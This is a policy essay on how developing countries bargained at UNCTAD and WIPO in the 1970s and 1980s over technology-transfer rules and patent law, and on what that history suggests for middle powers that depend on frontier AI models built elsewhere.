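# What nonaligned technology diplomacy in the 1970s and 1980s teaches middle powers about frontier AI

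## The nonaligned states of the 1970s and the middle powers of the AI era

In the 1970s and 1980s, developing countries used their majority at the United Nations to seek binding rules on how Western companies sold, licensed and shared industrial technology. They negotiated for most of two decades but won few of the rules they wanted. Today, governments almost everywhere outside the United States and China face a similar difficulty. Companies in those two countries build most of the strongest artificial intelligence systems, and other governments depend on these systems with little say in who may use them or on what terms. Many of these governments call themselves middle powers, and some talk of bargaining as a group, as the developing countries did.

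### The blocs and their votes

Two overlapping groups led the earlier campaign. The Non-Aligned Movement, whose leaders held their first summit in Belgrade in 1961, brought together states that had joined neither side in the Cold War. It was a political movement, and the Group of 77 did most of the economic bargaining. By the Group of 77's own account, seventy-seven developing countries founded it on 15 June 1964, when they signed a joint declaration at the end of the first United Nations Conference on Trade and Development in Geneva. That conference then became a permanent UN organisation, UNCTAD. The two groups' memberships never quite matched. Brazil, for example, was a leading voice in the Group of 77 but did not join the Non-Aligned Movement.

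UNCTAD sorted its members into four negotiating groups: Asia and Africa in Group A, the Western industrial countries and Japan in Group B, Latin America and the Caribbean in Group C, and the Soviet bloc in Group D. Groups A and C negotiated together as the Group of 77, opposite Group B. According to *UNCTAD at 50* (Toye 2014), Group B could work out its positions inside the OECD, the rich countries' economic organisation, while the Group of 77 had no think-tank until 1995 and could not agree on where to put a secretariat of its own or who should pay for it. Gamani Corea, who became head of UNCTAD in 1974, later said that UN officials had written much of the Group of 77's agenda.

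The Group of 77 had enough votes in the UN General Assembly, where each state has one, to carry nearly any resolution its members agreed on. But when developing countries tried voting as a bloc at Geneva in 1964, they soon found that outvoting a rich country achieved nothing if it still refused to make the concession. Richard Gardner, the American negotiator, expressed the rich countries' view that six countries, which conducted 70 per cent of world trade, would not submit to majority rule. The Assembly's resolutions on economic matters are also not binding. When it adopted its major economic programme on 1 May 1974, the delegate presenting the text said that carrying it out was now up to the member states, "individually and collectively".

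Technology raised a further obstacle because companies, rather than Western governments, owned the blueprints, patents and shop-floor know-how that the developing countries wanted. A government could cut a tariff itself, but even if it voted for every resolution on technology, it would have needed domestic law to hold its firms to the terms. A firm that disliked those terms could still have declined to sell.

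In the same years, the Group of 77 had a real veto but lost the leverage it provided. The group wanted the International Monetary Fund to steer some of its newly created reserve money into development aid. Voting together, its members could block any change to the Fund's founding articles, and the rich countries expected to need such a change because the system of fixed exchange rates had collapsed. Toye recounts that the rich countries then found they could manage with floating rates. They no longer needed the amendment as soon, and the aid proposal dropped off the agenda.

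### Oil and debt

Bargaining power did shift for a while. After war broke out in the Middle East in late 1973, the oil exporters' cartel, OPEC, restricted supply, and the price of a barrel rose from $3.02 to $11.60. This hurt most developing countries, which imported oil too, but it encouraged them politically. OPEC's members were developing countries that had acted together, controlled a commodity and forced the West to pay attention, and producers of copper, cocoa or tin could imagine doing the same.

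At their meeting in Algiers in September 1973, the non-aligned leaders had already asked for a special session of the General Assembly on raw materials and development. The session met the following spring and adopted the New International Economic Order, a programme for rewriting the rules of trade, finance and technology in developing countries' favour. In the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Establishment of a New International Economic Order* (1974), member states complained that developing countries held 70 per cent of the world's people and received 30 per cent of its income. The Declaration passed without a vote. The United States and many others in Group B did not oppose it, but they entered reservations strongly disapproving of parts of the accompanying programme.

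The advantage lasted less than a decade. A second oil shock in 1979 pushed the industrial countries towards recession, and voters there elected governments with little patience for managed markets. By September 1980 the two sides could not agree even on an agenda for further talks. The dialogue effectively ended at a summit in Cancún in October 1981, which Ronald Reagan attended only after the host had assured him that it would take no substantive decisions. Many developing countries had borrowed from Western banks at variable rates, and real interest rates rose from below zero in 1980 to 4 per cent in 1982. In August 1982 Mexico suspended payments on its foreign debt, and other countries followed it into crisis. Falling oil prices took away what was left of OPEC's hold. Developing countries had grown faster than rich ones between 1973 and 1980, averaging 3.2 per cent a year against 2.1 per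 cent, but in the 1980s, by Toye's account, their growth fell to virtually nothing. Governments that had been demanding new rules now needed emergency loans, which came with conditions.

Oil probably never gave the coalition much power over technology in particular. The leverage belonged to a few exporters, which had their own uses for it. Saudi Arabia, for example, wanted to invest its surplus in the industrial countries and buy modern weapons from them. The exporters' prestige helped the rest of the Group of 77 get a hearing, but it could not force a chemical company to license a process.

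### What the developing countries meant by technology transfer

Technology transfer is the passing on of the knowledge needed to make or run something, by licence, investment, training or aid. Selling a country tractors does not count, but teaching it to build them does. The phrase was still fairly new in the 1970s; Rath, in *Technology transfer and diffusion*, dates its first modern use to 1957. For developing countries, the stakes were political as well as economic. In a paper for UNCTAD's third conference in 1972, its staff recorded the argument that countries without technological capacity of their own would remain "economically and even politically dependent" on outsiders.

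Their demands appear in the *Programme of Action on the Establishment of a New International Economic Order*, which the UN General Assembly adopted with the Declaration. They included a code of conduct on technology transfer, access to modern technology on better terms, help with research in poor countries, and changes in commercial practice to "prevent abuse of the rights of sellers". Talks on the code of conduct went on until 1995.

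The fullest economic explanation of the abuse came from Constantine Vaitsos, an adviser in Lima to the Andean Pact, a group of South American states. In *Bargaining and the Distribution of Returns in the Purchase of Technology*, he explained that a company that has already developed a process loses none of its knowledge by sharing it, and that adapting the process for a new customer usually costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. A buyer who had to invent the process alone might spend millions, or fail. Any price between those two figures leaves both sides better off than no deal, so bargaining strength alone decides the price.

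Buyers also bargain badly, because judging what know-how is worth requires much of the knowledge they are trying to buy. Vaitsos saw the result in the contracts, which specified the buyer's payments but were vague about what the seller would teach.

He also found that 33 of 35 Colombian contracts for the supply of technical information required the buyer to purchase materials from the same seller. In a sample from the country's drug industry, he added up everything that foreign parent companies earned from their subsidiaries. Declared profits made up 3.4 per cent of the total and overcharging for materials 82.6 per cent. Royalties, the visible price that governments argued about, made up only 14 per cent. Terms like the purchase requirement, which limit what the buyer of a technology may do with it, are called restrictive practices. Another common one forbade exports. UNCTAD (1985) compares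 the licensee with a tenant under feudalism, who had no say over what he planted or where he sold it, but UNCTAD's own officials wrote that history and were not neutral.

The United Nations University's *The technology market*, a part of Rath's chapter, reports overpricing of 19 to 155 per cent in drug-industry samples from Colombia and 40 to almost 1,700 per cent in samples from Mexico. Ranges that wide, from one industry, show that overcharging happened but give little indication of the usual amount. Rath's better evidence is that, in many cases, fees dropped substantially when governments began to control technology payments, which suggests that sellers had been taking more than they needed.

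The sellers were only part of the explanation. Many licensees sold at high prices to a home market protected by tariffs, and had little reason to haggle over a fee they could pass on to their customers. Group B argued that problems of this sort were the developing countries' own doing. A marginal cost near zero also does not show that a fair price is near zero, since somebody has to pay for the research. Vaitsos had a partial reply. In petrochemicals, he noted, the firms that invented a product or process made only about 1 per cent of the later licence sales, and the rest went to imitators and engineering firms that had not paid for the original research. But this reply weakens the complaint about few sellers, because if imitators abounded, buyers could get the knowledge from many sources. Vaitsos himself believed that a buyer who split the package into its parts and shopped around could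 turn a near-monopoly into a competitive market. On this view, the developing countries lacked the ability to shop for technology more than they lacked the technology itself.

### Middle powers and frontier models

"Middle power" is an older and looser term than any of these. *The Middle Power Moment* (Patrick, 2026) traces it to the sixteenth-century Italian diplomat Giovanni Botero and finds that there is still no agreed definition or list. It suggests that the term could in principle cover most members of the G20 apart from the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) offers a more useful test for AI, which is whether a jurisdiction hosts a company that builds frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A middle power in this sense is a state with real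 economic or diplomatic weight that hosts no such company.

The dividing line comes from a Californian law that counts a model as frontier if its training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. By published estimates, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere both fall short, which makes France and Canada boundary cases. The number of operations is only a rough measure of a model's ability, so a government could reasonably dispute its classification. It could not easily dispute that it must govern models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax", as Schwab and colleagues put it. In the twenty jurisdictions they surveyed, only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions are in binding law, and outside the European Union none obliges a developer to evaluate its model.

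Whether a supplier can take back an AI model depends on who holds its weights, or parameters, the very large set of numbers that training produces. When a company keeps the weights to itself, inference, which means running the trained model to get answers, usually happens on computers that the company controls or rents, so the customer needs the supplier's continuing consent. In June 2026, an American order cut off foreign users of the models of Anthropic, a leading American developer. Anyone with enough hardware can download and run an open-weight model, and the supplier cannot recall the copy. But as with tractors, having a model is different from being able to build one. Someone who downloads a model can run and modify it, but may still not know how to train the next one.

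Governments have responded mainly with sovereign AI and hedging. Sovereign AI is a state's effort to control some or all of the models, computing power, data and rules that its use of AI depends on. Hedging means keeping several suppliers or fallbacks so that no single power can cut the state off. In Patrick's account, middle powers can either side with Washington or Beijing, or hedge to keep some freedom of policy.

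The middle powers of the AI era come from both sides of the earlier disputes over technology. India and Brazil are members of the Group of 77. But in 1981, when UNCTAD's board voted by 75 to 16 to ask for a report on common approaches to national technology laws, Canada, France, West Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom all voted against, along with the United States. South Korea moved from Group A to Group B in July 2021, and was the first country UNCTAD had ever reclassified as developed, according to The Korea Times (2021). A coalition of middle powers today would therefore include both former sellers and former buyers of technology. It would be far richer than the Group of 77, but its members would have less shared history to hold them together.

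### Five questions

Asking the same five questions of each case helps in comparing cases this far apart: what the weaker side sought, who could refuse it, what the weaker side could withhold in return, who broke with their own side, and what lasted.

The centrepiece of the New International Economic Order was a plan to steady the prices of raw materials. UNCTAD sought a $6 billion common fund to finance stockpiles of ten commodities. The industrial countries would have had to pay much of the bill, and they could refuse. Rubber producers had something to withhold. They had agreed terms among themselves and threatened to act alone, and theirs was the only new commodity agreement that the talks of 1976 to 1980 produced. Producers of other commodities showed little interest in limiting supply. Latin American countries that already had control over a commodity, such as coffee, broke ranks by insisting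 that the fund work only through separate agreements for each product, and the oil exporters declined to contribute enough money to be decisive. By Toye's account, a much smaller fund came into effect in 1988, when the rubber agreement was the only price-stabilising agreement left for it to support.

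## The United Nations code on technology transfer, 1974 to 1995

Developing countries were buyers of technology, so they could not threaten to sell on their own terms as rubber producers could. Instead they tried to write rules for the sellers, mainly through an international code of conduct. Governments negotiated the code for about ten years, broke off in 1985 over one paragraph about companies and their subsidiaries, and never adopted it.

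### Origins

At UNCTAD's third conference, in Santiago in 1972, governments asked the organisation's staff to study possible international legislation on technology transfer. That December, President Salvador Allende of Chile told the General Assembly that the American company ITT had interfered in his country's politics. Sauvant (2014), in *The Negotiations of the United Nations Code of Conduct on Transnational Corporations*, credits the speech with moving governments to act against the power of transnational companies. They then tried to write rules on several subjects, including technology.

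The Pugwash Conferences, a nongovernmental network of scientists best known for its work on nuclear weapons, wrote the first draft of a technology code in Geneva in April 1974, weeks before the General Assembly called for a code in its programme for a New International Economic Order. The American licensing lawyer Homer Blair, in *United Nations International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology*, attributed the push to economists from developing countries, whom UNCTAD's committee on technology encouraged and helped. In *International Technology Transfer*, Blair (1981) wrote that many supporters expected a code to increase the flow of technology to poor countries markedly, and that some blamed those countries' troubles on terms that were "unfair & onerous". The hope for more technology is in tension with the hope for better terms, since a rule that costs a seller money also gives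 it a reason to license less.

Government experts worked on drafts of the code from 1976, and a full negotiating conference opened on 16 October 1978. It met in six sessions, the last ending in Geneva on 5 June 1985. Two years later UNCTAD asked six outside experts, most of them lawyers, how the talks might still succeed. It published their report and papers in *Draft International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology* (1988). The experts reported significant progress between 1976 and 1980 and very little afterwards.

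### The draft of 1985

UNCTAD's *Draft international code of conduct on the transfer of technology* (1985) shows the text as it stood when the conference stopped. The staff put disputed words in square brackets and marked most of them with asterisks to show which bloc wanted them: one for the Group of 77, two for Group B and three for the Soviet bloc, Group D.

| Chapter | Agreed by June 1985 | Still in dispute |
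|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Cooperation on technology as a "decisive step" towards a New International Economic Order | Group of 77: governments "ensure" that firms conform to a "legally binding" code. Group B: governments "encourage" firms to follow "guidelines" |
| 1. Definitions and scope | Technology transfer as the transfer of "systematic knowledge"; a mere sale or lease of goods does not count | Group of 77 and Group D: the code also covers some deals inside one country where a foreign company controls one side. Group B: only deals that cross a border |
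| 2. Objectives and principles | Balanced bargaining positions; respect for the buyer country's laws and for patents granted under national law | Whether firms "shall" or "should" refrain from restrictive practices |
| 3. National regulation | A state's right to regulate technology contracts | Nothing |
| 4. Restrictive practices | Fourteen types of licence term to list | The title, the opening paragraph, six more practices and many qualifying words |
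| 5. Duties of buyer and seller | Honest negotiation, reasonable prices, warnings of known health and safety risks | How long the buyer must keep secrets |
| 6. Special treatment for developing countries | Help from rich countries' governments with information, research, training and credit | Nothing |
| 7. International collaboration | Exchange of information; consultations on harmonising laws | Group B: the word "business" in "restrictive business practices" |
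| 8. Institutions | An UNCTAD body to study and report, with no power to judge governments or firms | Which committee; whether a later review should aim at a binding treaty |
| 9. Applicable law and disputes | No text | Everything, though the blocs were close on arbitration |

Group B gave way most easily on promises that placed little burden on its companies. In chapter 6 the rich countries' governments agreed that they should give developing countries the "freest and fullest possible access" to technologies outside private hands. For technologies that private firms controlled, which were most of what the developing countries wanted, the governments promised to ease access only "to the extent practicable". Stanislaw Soltysinski, a Polish lawyer who wrote one of the experts' papers, noticed that the settled chapters covered matters on which few countries had compulsory laws, so hardly any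 country had to change a statute to accept them.

Chapter 3 was more useful to the developing countries. Group B accepted in it that a state may register technology contracts, require official approval for them, regulate their prices and set terms for renegotiating them, provided that it treats all parties fairly and keeps its international obligations. Chapter 5 also reflected Vaitsos's advice to split the package into its parts. Under that chapter, a seller should give the buyer separate information on each element of the offer, on request and as far as practicable.

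The disputed text changed little in the last years. The general principle that states may regulate technology transfer was still in brackets in UNCTAD's *Draft international code of conduct on the transfer of technology* (1980), but the blocs had agreed on it by UNCTAD's *Draft international code of conduct on the transfer of technology* (1983). After two more years of talks, they were still arguing over the word "or" in the first of the listed practices.

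### Binding or voluntary

The Group of 77 wanted a treaty. Its proposed preamble called a legally binding instrument "the only form capable of effectively regulating the transfer of technology". Group B offered guidelines. Group D agreed with the Group of 77 on using mandatory verbs, so that firms "shall conform", but proposed saying only that the code "is established", which left the code's legal force open. All three wordings appear unchanged in the 1980 and 1985 drafts.

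In practice the Group of 77 had retreated further than its bracketed text suggests. By 1985 it was negotiating a voluntary code, which the General Assembly would adopt by resolution, and had put off the question of whether to make it binding to a review conference five years later. The conference president's compromise text that year described the code as "universally acceptable recommendations".

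Soltysinski thought that both sides had avoided the more basic question of whether governments would have to change their own laws. The Group of 77 had proposed that nothing in chapter 4 should excuse conduct that was unlawful under national law. This meant that each government could keep or pass any law it liked, including one that contradicted the code. Group B was also content with the idea, because its competition authorities would not have to change anything. Soltysinski concluded that a code on these terms would bind nobody who could enforce it, and that private companies were unlikely to measure their own contracts against its vague standards. The objection is hard to answer, because a binding code of this kind would have put the developing countries' demands into international law without giving anyone the job of carrying them out.

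### Which country's law

The Group of 77 first proposed that when firms in different countries signed a contract, the law of the buyer's country should determine whether it was valid, how the parties must perform it and what it meant. That country would also have jurisdiction over disputes, and the firms could go to private arbitration only if its law allowed them to. Group B wanted the firms to choose the law and the arbitrators themselves. Under that rule, a seller with more bargaining power would usually get its choice.

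The positions came closer. In May 1985 the Group of 77 proposed that the firms could choose the law governing their contract if the buyer's country permitted it. The conference president's version let them choose freely, but their choice could not displace rules that "cannot be derogated from by contract". François Dessemontet, a Swiss law professor among the experts, gave an example of how free choice and such rules fit together. If a health authority takes a licensed drug off the market as dangerous, the firms cannot escape its ruling by choosing another country's law. They can still agree on who bears the loss, or leave that to the law they have chosen.

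Soltysinski called this a sham compromise. A government in the Group of 77 could fear that it put freedom of contract first, while Group B could fear that it let a state declare anything compulsory, including the price. He suggested that states should not apply their public-policy rules to purely commercial terms. Luiz Olavo Baptista, a Brazilian lawyer, saw a double standard in Group B's position. Group B insisted on its right to block technology exports for national security, which is a kind of public policy, but did not want to give development the same standing. The experts who met in 1987 nevertheless endorsed the president's wording, so this dispute could probably have been settled if chapter 4 had been.

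### Two tests for a licence term

Negotiators agreed fairly easily on a list of objectionable licence terms. Joel Davidow, an American lawyer, traced most entries in the early drafts to Mexican and Brazilian regulations, which he found had been influenced by American and European competition rulings. The fourteen practices on the list in 1985 included bans on exports, limits on the buyer's own research, forced purchases from the seller and clauses that stopped the buyer from challenging the seller's patents. The Group of 77 wanted six more, such as caps on production and contracts of unlimited length, and Group D supported five of them. Group B kept adding qualifiers, so that in its version a seller should not "unreasonably" restrict research or "unduly" impose unwanted goods.

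The negotiators had difficulty defining when a listed practice was wrong. They had to do this in the chapter's opening paragraph, which they called the chapeau, and each side proposed its own test.

Group B supported the competition test, which came from antitrust law and assumes that licences are useful and always restrict somebody to some degree. Under this test, a term is objectionable only if it limits competition more than the seller needs to protect and exploit its rights, and would also significantly reduce competition in a relevant market. The Group of 77 supported the development test, under which a listed term is objectionable if it restrains trade or harms the international flow of technology, particularly where it holds back the economic and technological development of the buyer's country.

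Suppose a Swiss company licenses a dyeing process to an independent textile firm in Kenya. The licence has a grant-back clause, which obliges the Kenyan firm to give any improvement it makes to the Swiss company alone, without payment. Two years later the Kenyan engineers find a way to run the process with half the water.

The clause is the first entry on the draft's list. Group B's wording covers grant-backs that are both exclusive and unpaid. The Group of 77 wanted "or" between the two conditions, so that either would be enough. The Kenyan clause meets both, so it falls under either wording. If the Swiss company had paid fairly for the exclusive right, the Group of 77's wording would still have covered the clause, but Group B's would have covered it only if the company was also abusing a dominant position in the market.

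An official who applies the competition test would first ask what the Swiss company needs. The company has a fair worry that it could be shut out of a better version of its own process, but a right to use the improvement would protect it without stopping the Kenyan firm from licensing the improvement to others. The clause therefore restricts more than it needs to. The official would then ask how much competition the clause removes. The clause stands if a dozen firms sell comparable dyeing processes, because the loss of one small rival hardly changes the market, but it falls if the Swiss company dominates the market.

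An official applying the development test would look at what Kenya loses. The textile firm cannot license its own discovery to other Kenyan mills, and it has less reason to pay for research. Those losses are the same whether there are twelve rival processes or none, so the official would probably reject the clause. But the official might decide that Kenya is better off with the process on poor terms than without it. Carlos Correa, an Argentine official who took part in the 1987 review, conceded that the content of the test depended on each country's philosophy of development. The development test had nothing comparable to the decades of court decisions behind the competition test, so a company would find it hard to know in advance which clauses were safe.

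If the Swiss company owns the Kenyan firm, the competition test has almost nothing to measure, because a parent and its subsidiary are not rivals and the parent can direct the subsidiary's research with or without a licence clause. The experts concluded that the test is "logically inapplicable" to such dealings. Kenya still loses about as much, because the improvement leaves the country and other mills cannot get it.

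Both sides had a serious case on whether the code should cover dealings between parent companies and their subsidiaries. Davidow argued that judging what a company may demand of another company it owns amounts to regulating foreign investment, and that the only standard for doing so was national interest, which differs from state to state. But Vaitsos's figures on overcharging in Colombia, which had done much to start the campaign, covered what foreign drug companies took from their own subsidiaries. A code that exempted parents and subsidiaries would have left out the dealings he had found most costly.

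### The breakdown

By 31 May 1985 the negotiators had reduced the problem to one sentence with alternative wordings in brackets. Under the draft, practices between related companies should either "not be considered inappropriate" in view of their special relationship or "be considered appropriate". A final bracket added the condition "provided they comply with national laws and declared development policies".

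Raghavan (1985), in *United Nations*, reported from Geneva that the delegates worked on this sentence through Thursday night, and then until four on Saturday morning, before giving up. His sources in the Group of 77 said the hard-liners in the Western group, which they named as the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States, would reject any version that in effect made transnational companies obey the buyer country's laws.

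This is one side's account, and it probably simplifies the Western objection. Davidow thought it obvious that companies must obey national law, and UNCTAD's staff later found that a general reference to national law in the chapter was broadly acceptable to all delegations. Western delegations may have objected instead to the phrase "declared development policies". A company can look up a law, but a government can declare a policy at any time, and the sentence would have made breaching that policy a breach of an international code. A footnote in the draft gave alternative wording that mentioned only laws and regulations. The talks still failed, so this account may have been right about at least some of the delegations.

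Consultations continued without result. The 1987 experts advised the Group of 77, in effect, to concede. They proposed the competition test for chapter 4, which would exclude parents and subsidiaries, and noted that governments could still apply a development test under their own laws. Correa explained that debt and stagnation had weakened the developing countries' bargaining position since the 1970s, and that they had no chance of winning approval for their own test. If the talks ended, he warned, the subject would probably move to the world trade talks under GATT, and ten years' progress might be lost. He wanted governments to consider accepting the draft as it was, to keep the chapters that largely reflected the developing countries' views.

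In 1992 UNCTAD's eighth conference recognised that the conditions for full agreement on the code "do not currently exist", and the General Assembly repeated the finding the next year. In UNCTAD's *Negotiations on an International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology* (1995), the Secretary-General advised governments either to suspend the negotiations formally or to publish the results and close the discussion. The Secretary-General also noted that the 1994 trade agreement on patents had meanwhile adopted the competition test.

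Davidow had suggested another solution in 1987, which was to move the question of parents and subsidiaries into the separate UN code on transnational corporations. That code was never adopted either. Governments had begun drafting it in the late 1970s as general rules on how such companies should behave and how host countries should treat them. Sauvant, who helped service the talks as a UN official, recalls that Western governments at first saw an advantage in it, because a code with every country's support would have reduced criticism of their companies. That aim faded as the talks went on.

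### What the developing countries obtained

The Group of 77 did get one set of rules passed. In December 1980 the General Assembly adopted voluntary principles on restrictive business practices, such as cartels and abuse of market power, which governments had negotiated through UNCTAD. The principles followed the competition test and made a partial exception for companies under common ownership, the two points that Group B later defended in the technology talks. In May 1985 Group B used the 1980 rules as a precedent and proposed to settle chapter 4 by reference to them. Soltysinski observed that the Group of 77's proposal at that session was less conciliatory on related companies than the rules it had accepted five years earlier.

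The developing countries also asked for money, at the UN Conference on Science and Technology for Development in Vienna in August 1979. The Physics Today news item *Keyworth proposed science adviser* (1981) gives their demand as $2 billion a year. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (Vance, 1979), written about two weeks before the conference, mentions a $2 billion fund but does not say the sum was yearly. Vance preferred a two-year, $250 million fund proposed by the head of the UN's development programme. He recommended that the United States give up to $25 million a year, and never more than a fifth of the total, if other donors paid their share and Congress was willing. Carter did not mark a decision on that recommendation.

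The conference agreed on the smaller fund, with voluntary contributions. It failed to agree on much else, and the official United Nations report has an annex of about fourteen pages on the unsettled points. In March 1980 governments pledged between $40 million and $50 million. By the middle of 1981 the fund had raised $40 million to $45 million. This was about a sixth of its target and, if the demand was yearly, about a hundredth of what the developing countries had sought for the same two years. Between 80 and 90 countries had made pledges, but most were poor and could promise little. Italy, Canada, the Netherlands and the Scandinavian countries had committed themselves, but France and Britain had not. The United States had offered to match 20 per cent of other contributions but had committed nothing. The fund's director thought pressing the new Reagan administration might do harm.

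By May 1981 the fund had received 850 proposals and approved 44, including one for a technical dictionary in Ethiopia's national language. In 1985 the General Assembly called another pledging conference to keep the scheme running (UN General Assembly, *United Nations Financing System for Science and Technology for Development*, 1985). The scheme closed at the end of 1986, and its resources passed to a smaller arrangement under the UN's development programme (UIA, *United Nations Fund for Science and Technology for Development*, an entry in a directory of international organisations).

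The draft code had some effect on national law. Dessemontet counted about forty countries that required firms to register technology contracts, and Soltysinski reported that some states had begun to write agreed parts of the draft into their own regulations. It is hard to say how much of this the code caused, because some of the national rules came first and supplied the list of practices in the early drafts. The code's influence was also fading by 1987, when several developing countries were already applying their controls on technology less strictly.

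### Why the code failed

In *Structural Conflict* (1985), the American political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that poor states are vulnerable to world markets and so use their votes in international organisations to replace market rules with political ones. He doubted that such gains could last where they departed too far from the real distribution of power, because strong states can ignore an organisation or leave it. The code's history fits this argument well. Group B could refuse any clause, and it refused those that would have cost its companies most. The timing also fits, though it is weaker evidence. Agreement came quickly while the oil exporters' prestige was high and almost stopped after 1980, but negotiators usually settle the easy points first, so the talks might have slowed then whatever the price of oil.

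The one thing developing countries could withhold was a single, predictable set of rules. After the breakdown, a delegate told Raghavan that each country would now have to take its own measures, and that companies might want a code once they were caught between conflicting national laws. The 1987 experts made a similar argument to the sellers. But the threat depended on governments keeping strict laws, and countries deep in debt were relaxing theirs to attract foreign investment.

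Robert Rothstein put more of the blame on the way the blocs bargained. In *Global Bargaining* (1979), a study of UNCTAD's commodity talks, he described how each group had to build a common position among governments with very different interests before it could meet the other side. The resulting package had something for everyone, and the group could hardly trade it away without splitting. The technology talks ran the same way. Before UNCTAD's fifth conference, for example, Group of 77 ministers spent five days in Arusha in February 1979 on *The Arusha Programme of Collective Self-Reliance and Framework for Negotiations* (1979).

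Bloc bargaining may also have hidden a possible deal. Baptista noted that European courts asked whether a firm had abused a dominant position, while American courts weighed whether a restraint was reasonable, and he thought the European idea was closer to what the developing countries proposed. Japan and Spain, both in Group B, had regulated technology imports. A smaller negotiation among willing states might have used these differences within Group B. Baptista suggested a version of this, in which one region would adopt the code first and others would join later. The 1980 rules count against Rothstein's explanation, because the same groups agreed on them in the same organisation. Bloc bargaining slowed agreement but did not prevent it when Group B liked the terms.

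A third explanation is that governments changed their minds about economics. *Technology Transfer* (Waibel and Alford, 2012) connects the agenda of the 1970s and 1980s with dependence theory, the view that poor countries stay poor when they join the world economy on terms that others set. UNCTAD's *Transfer of Technology* (2001) contrasts the older approach, in which a government outlaws terms that unduly favour the technology's owner, with a market-based one that relies on patents and competition law. The 1987 experts found that competition authorities in rich countries had also become more permissive about licensing, so that even the competition test now offered buyers less than it had in 1978.

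Changed doctrine explains why nobody revived the code better than it explains the breakdown, because the Group of 77 was still defending the development test in May 1985. It is also unclear whether governments chose the new policies freely, since the experts listed debt first among the pressures behind them. This brings the explanation closer to Krasner's. In *Transfer of technology and IPRs*, published by the campaigning group Third World Network, K. M. Gopakumar rejects altogether the idea that governments changed their minds. Gopakumar argues that the companies and their home governments built up patent rights to prevent any real transfer.

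A working group of UNCTAD's member governments reported in the early 1990s that gaining technological capability was not "instantaneous, costless or automatic", even when the technology was already widely used elsewhere. Firms need skills, technical services and close dealings with suppliers and other firms. The group also found that foreign investment went most readily to countries that had already strengthened their capability. If this is right, fairer contracts under a code would have saved buyers money, as the fall in fees under national controls suggests, but would not have taught them much.

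The finding came from governments that had by then largely accepted market-based policies, so it is not independent of the change in doctrine. But Vaitsos had made a similar argument twenty years earlier, that buyers lacked the ability to shop for technology. Contract terms still matter, because several of the fourteen practices directly affect learning. A licence that forbids the buyer to do research, adapt the process or keep its own improvements takes away the work by which a firm learns.

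## Patent rules, from the Paris Convention talks to the 1994 trade agreement

When Correa warned in 1987 that technology rules might move to the world trade talks, patents were already part of those talks. While UNCTAD's members argued over licence terms, developing countries were also trying to change the main patent treaty, the Paris Convention, at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and copyright. They reached a compromise text, but the compromise collapsed. The United States took the subject to the trade talks, where it could offer or deny access to its market. The resulting 1994 agreement protected patent owners far more strongly than the treaty developing countries had tried to weaken.

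### What developing countries wanted from the Paris Convention

A patent lets its owner stop others from making or selling an invention for a number of years in the country that grants it. The Paris Convention of 1883 left each member free to decide which inventions to patent, but it limited what a government could do to a patent once it was granted. Article 5A, which IPPT's *Article 5* reproduces, let governments issue compulsory licences, which allow someone to use a patent without its owner's consent. These licences were meant to prevent abuses such as "failure to work" the patent, meaning not using the invention in the country. A government could cancel a patent only where compulsory licences would not have been enough, and only two years after issuing the first one. It could not cancel a patent because the product was imported from another member state.

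These rules suited countries whose firms held patents abroad. According to *Who Owns the Knowledge Economy?* (Drahos and Braithwaite, 2004), nationals of developing countries held about 1 per cent of the world's 3.5 million patents in the 1970s. A foreign drug company could take out a patent in a poor country, supply the market from its plants at home, and use the patent to keep local firms from making the drug.

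The American political scientist Susan Sell sets out the developing countries' demands in The WIPO Journal (2011). They wanted foreign owners to be required to work their patents locally, themselves or through a licensee, and they wanted the treaty to specify that importing did not count as working a patent. An owner who failed to do so would face an exclusive compulsory licence or, fairly soon, the loss of the patent.

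The 1967 version of the treaty allowed only non-exclusive licences when an owner failed to work a patent, so the owner could keep competing with the licensee. A local firm had little reason to build a factory if the foreign company could undersell it. An exclusive licence would have solved this by barring the owner from using its own patent, which the United States considered little better than expropriation. Owners also objected on practical grounds, since few products justify a separate factory in every country that grants a patent.

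### Nairobi and the deadlock

Governments had revised the Convention six times by 1967. All the host cities except Washington were in Europe (CEIPI and ICTSD, *Rethinking International Intellectual Property Law*, 2015). But WIPO's staff had been persuading newly independent states to join, and by the mid-1980s developing countries made up two-thirds of the members. India stayed out, and said in 1974 that it wanted the treaty improved first.

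The next revision conference opened in February 1980. American delegates hoped for stronger patent protection but had to defend the protection they already had. At the second session, in Nairobi in 1981, negotiators agreed on a compromise that allowed exclusive compulsory licences where an owner had abused its patent. The United States and Switzerland objected, but the other Western countries let the text through, and the negotiators believed they had made real progress. When they met again in 1982, Group B flatly rejected the Nairobi text.

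The developing countries then found that the existing treaty was better for them than they had thought. A respected legal guide from 1968 argued that Article 5A's limits applied only to licences granted because the owner had failed to work the patent, and that a government could issue any licence it liked in the public interest, including an exclusive one. At the fourth session, in 1984, the United States replied that it was unhappy with the 1967 text too, and that it would not accept exclusive licences on any ground. Sell takes this as the first hint that Washington wanted stronger rights for patent owners, not merely to block the other side's proposals. Drahos and Braithwaite date the final deadlock to June 1985, the same month the talks on the technology code broke off.

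The deadlock did little harm to the developing countries at first. The old text still let them license patents and refuse patents on medicines altogether, and India had not joined the treaty and was not bound by it. By 1984 the United States was the side that needed a new agreement.

### The move to the trade talks

American companies had spent several years preparing to move the negotiation to a body where their side had more bargaining power, a tactic known as forum shifting. The drug company Pfizer did much to bring about the move. India's 1970 patent law covered processes for making medicines but not the medicines themselves, so an Indian firm could sell a drug if it found another way to make it. Developing countries never accounted for more than about 10 to 12 per cent of Pfizer's sales. But Indian firms were by then exporting cheap medicines, which prompted awkward questions about why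 medicines cost more elsewhere.

In July 1982, in the *New York Times*, a Pfizer executive accused Brazil, India, Mexico, South Korea and other countries of stealing American inventions. Most of the countries he named had broken no law, because a patent applies only in the country that grants it. Pfizer's chief executive, Edmund Pratt, also chaired a committee of business leaders that advised the US Trade Representative, the president's chief trade negotiator. The committee planned to seek a binding code in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), press individual countries in the meantime, and threaten sanctions where that failed.

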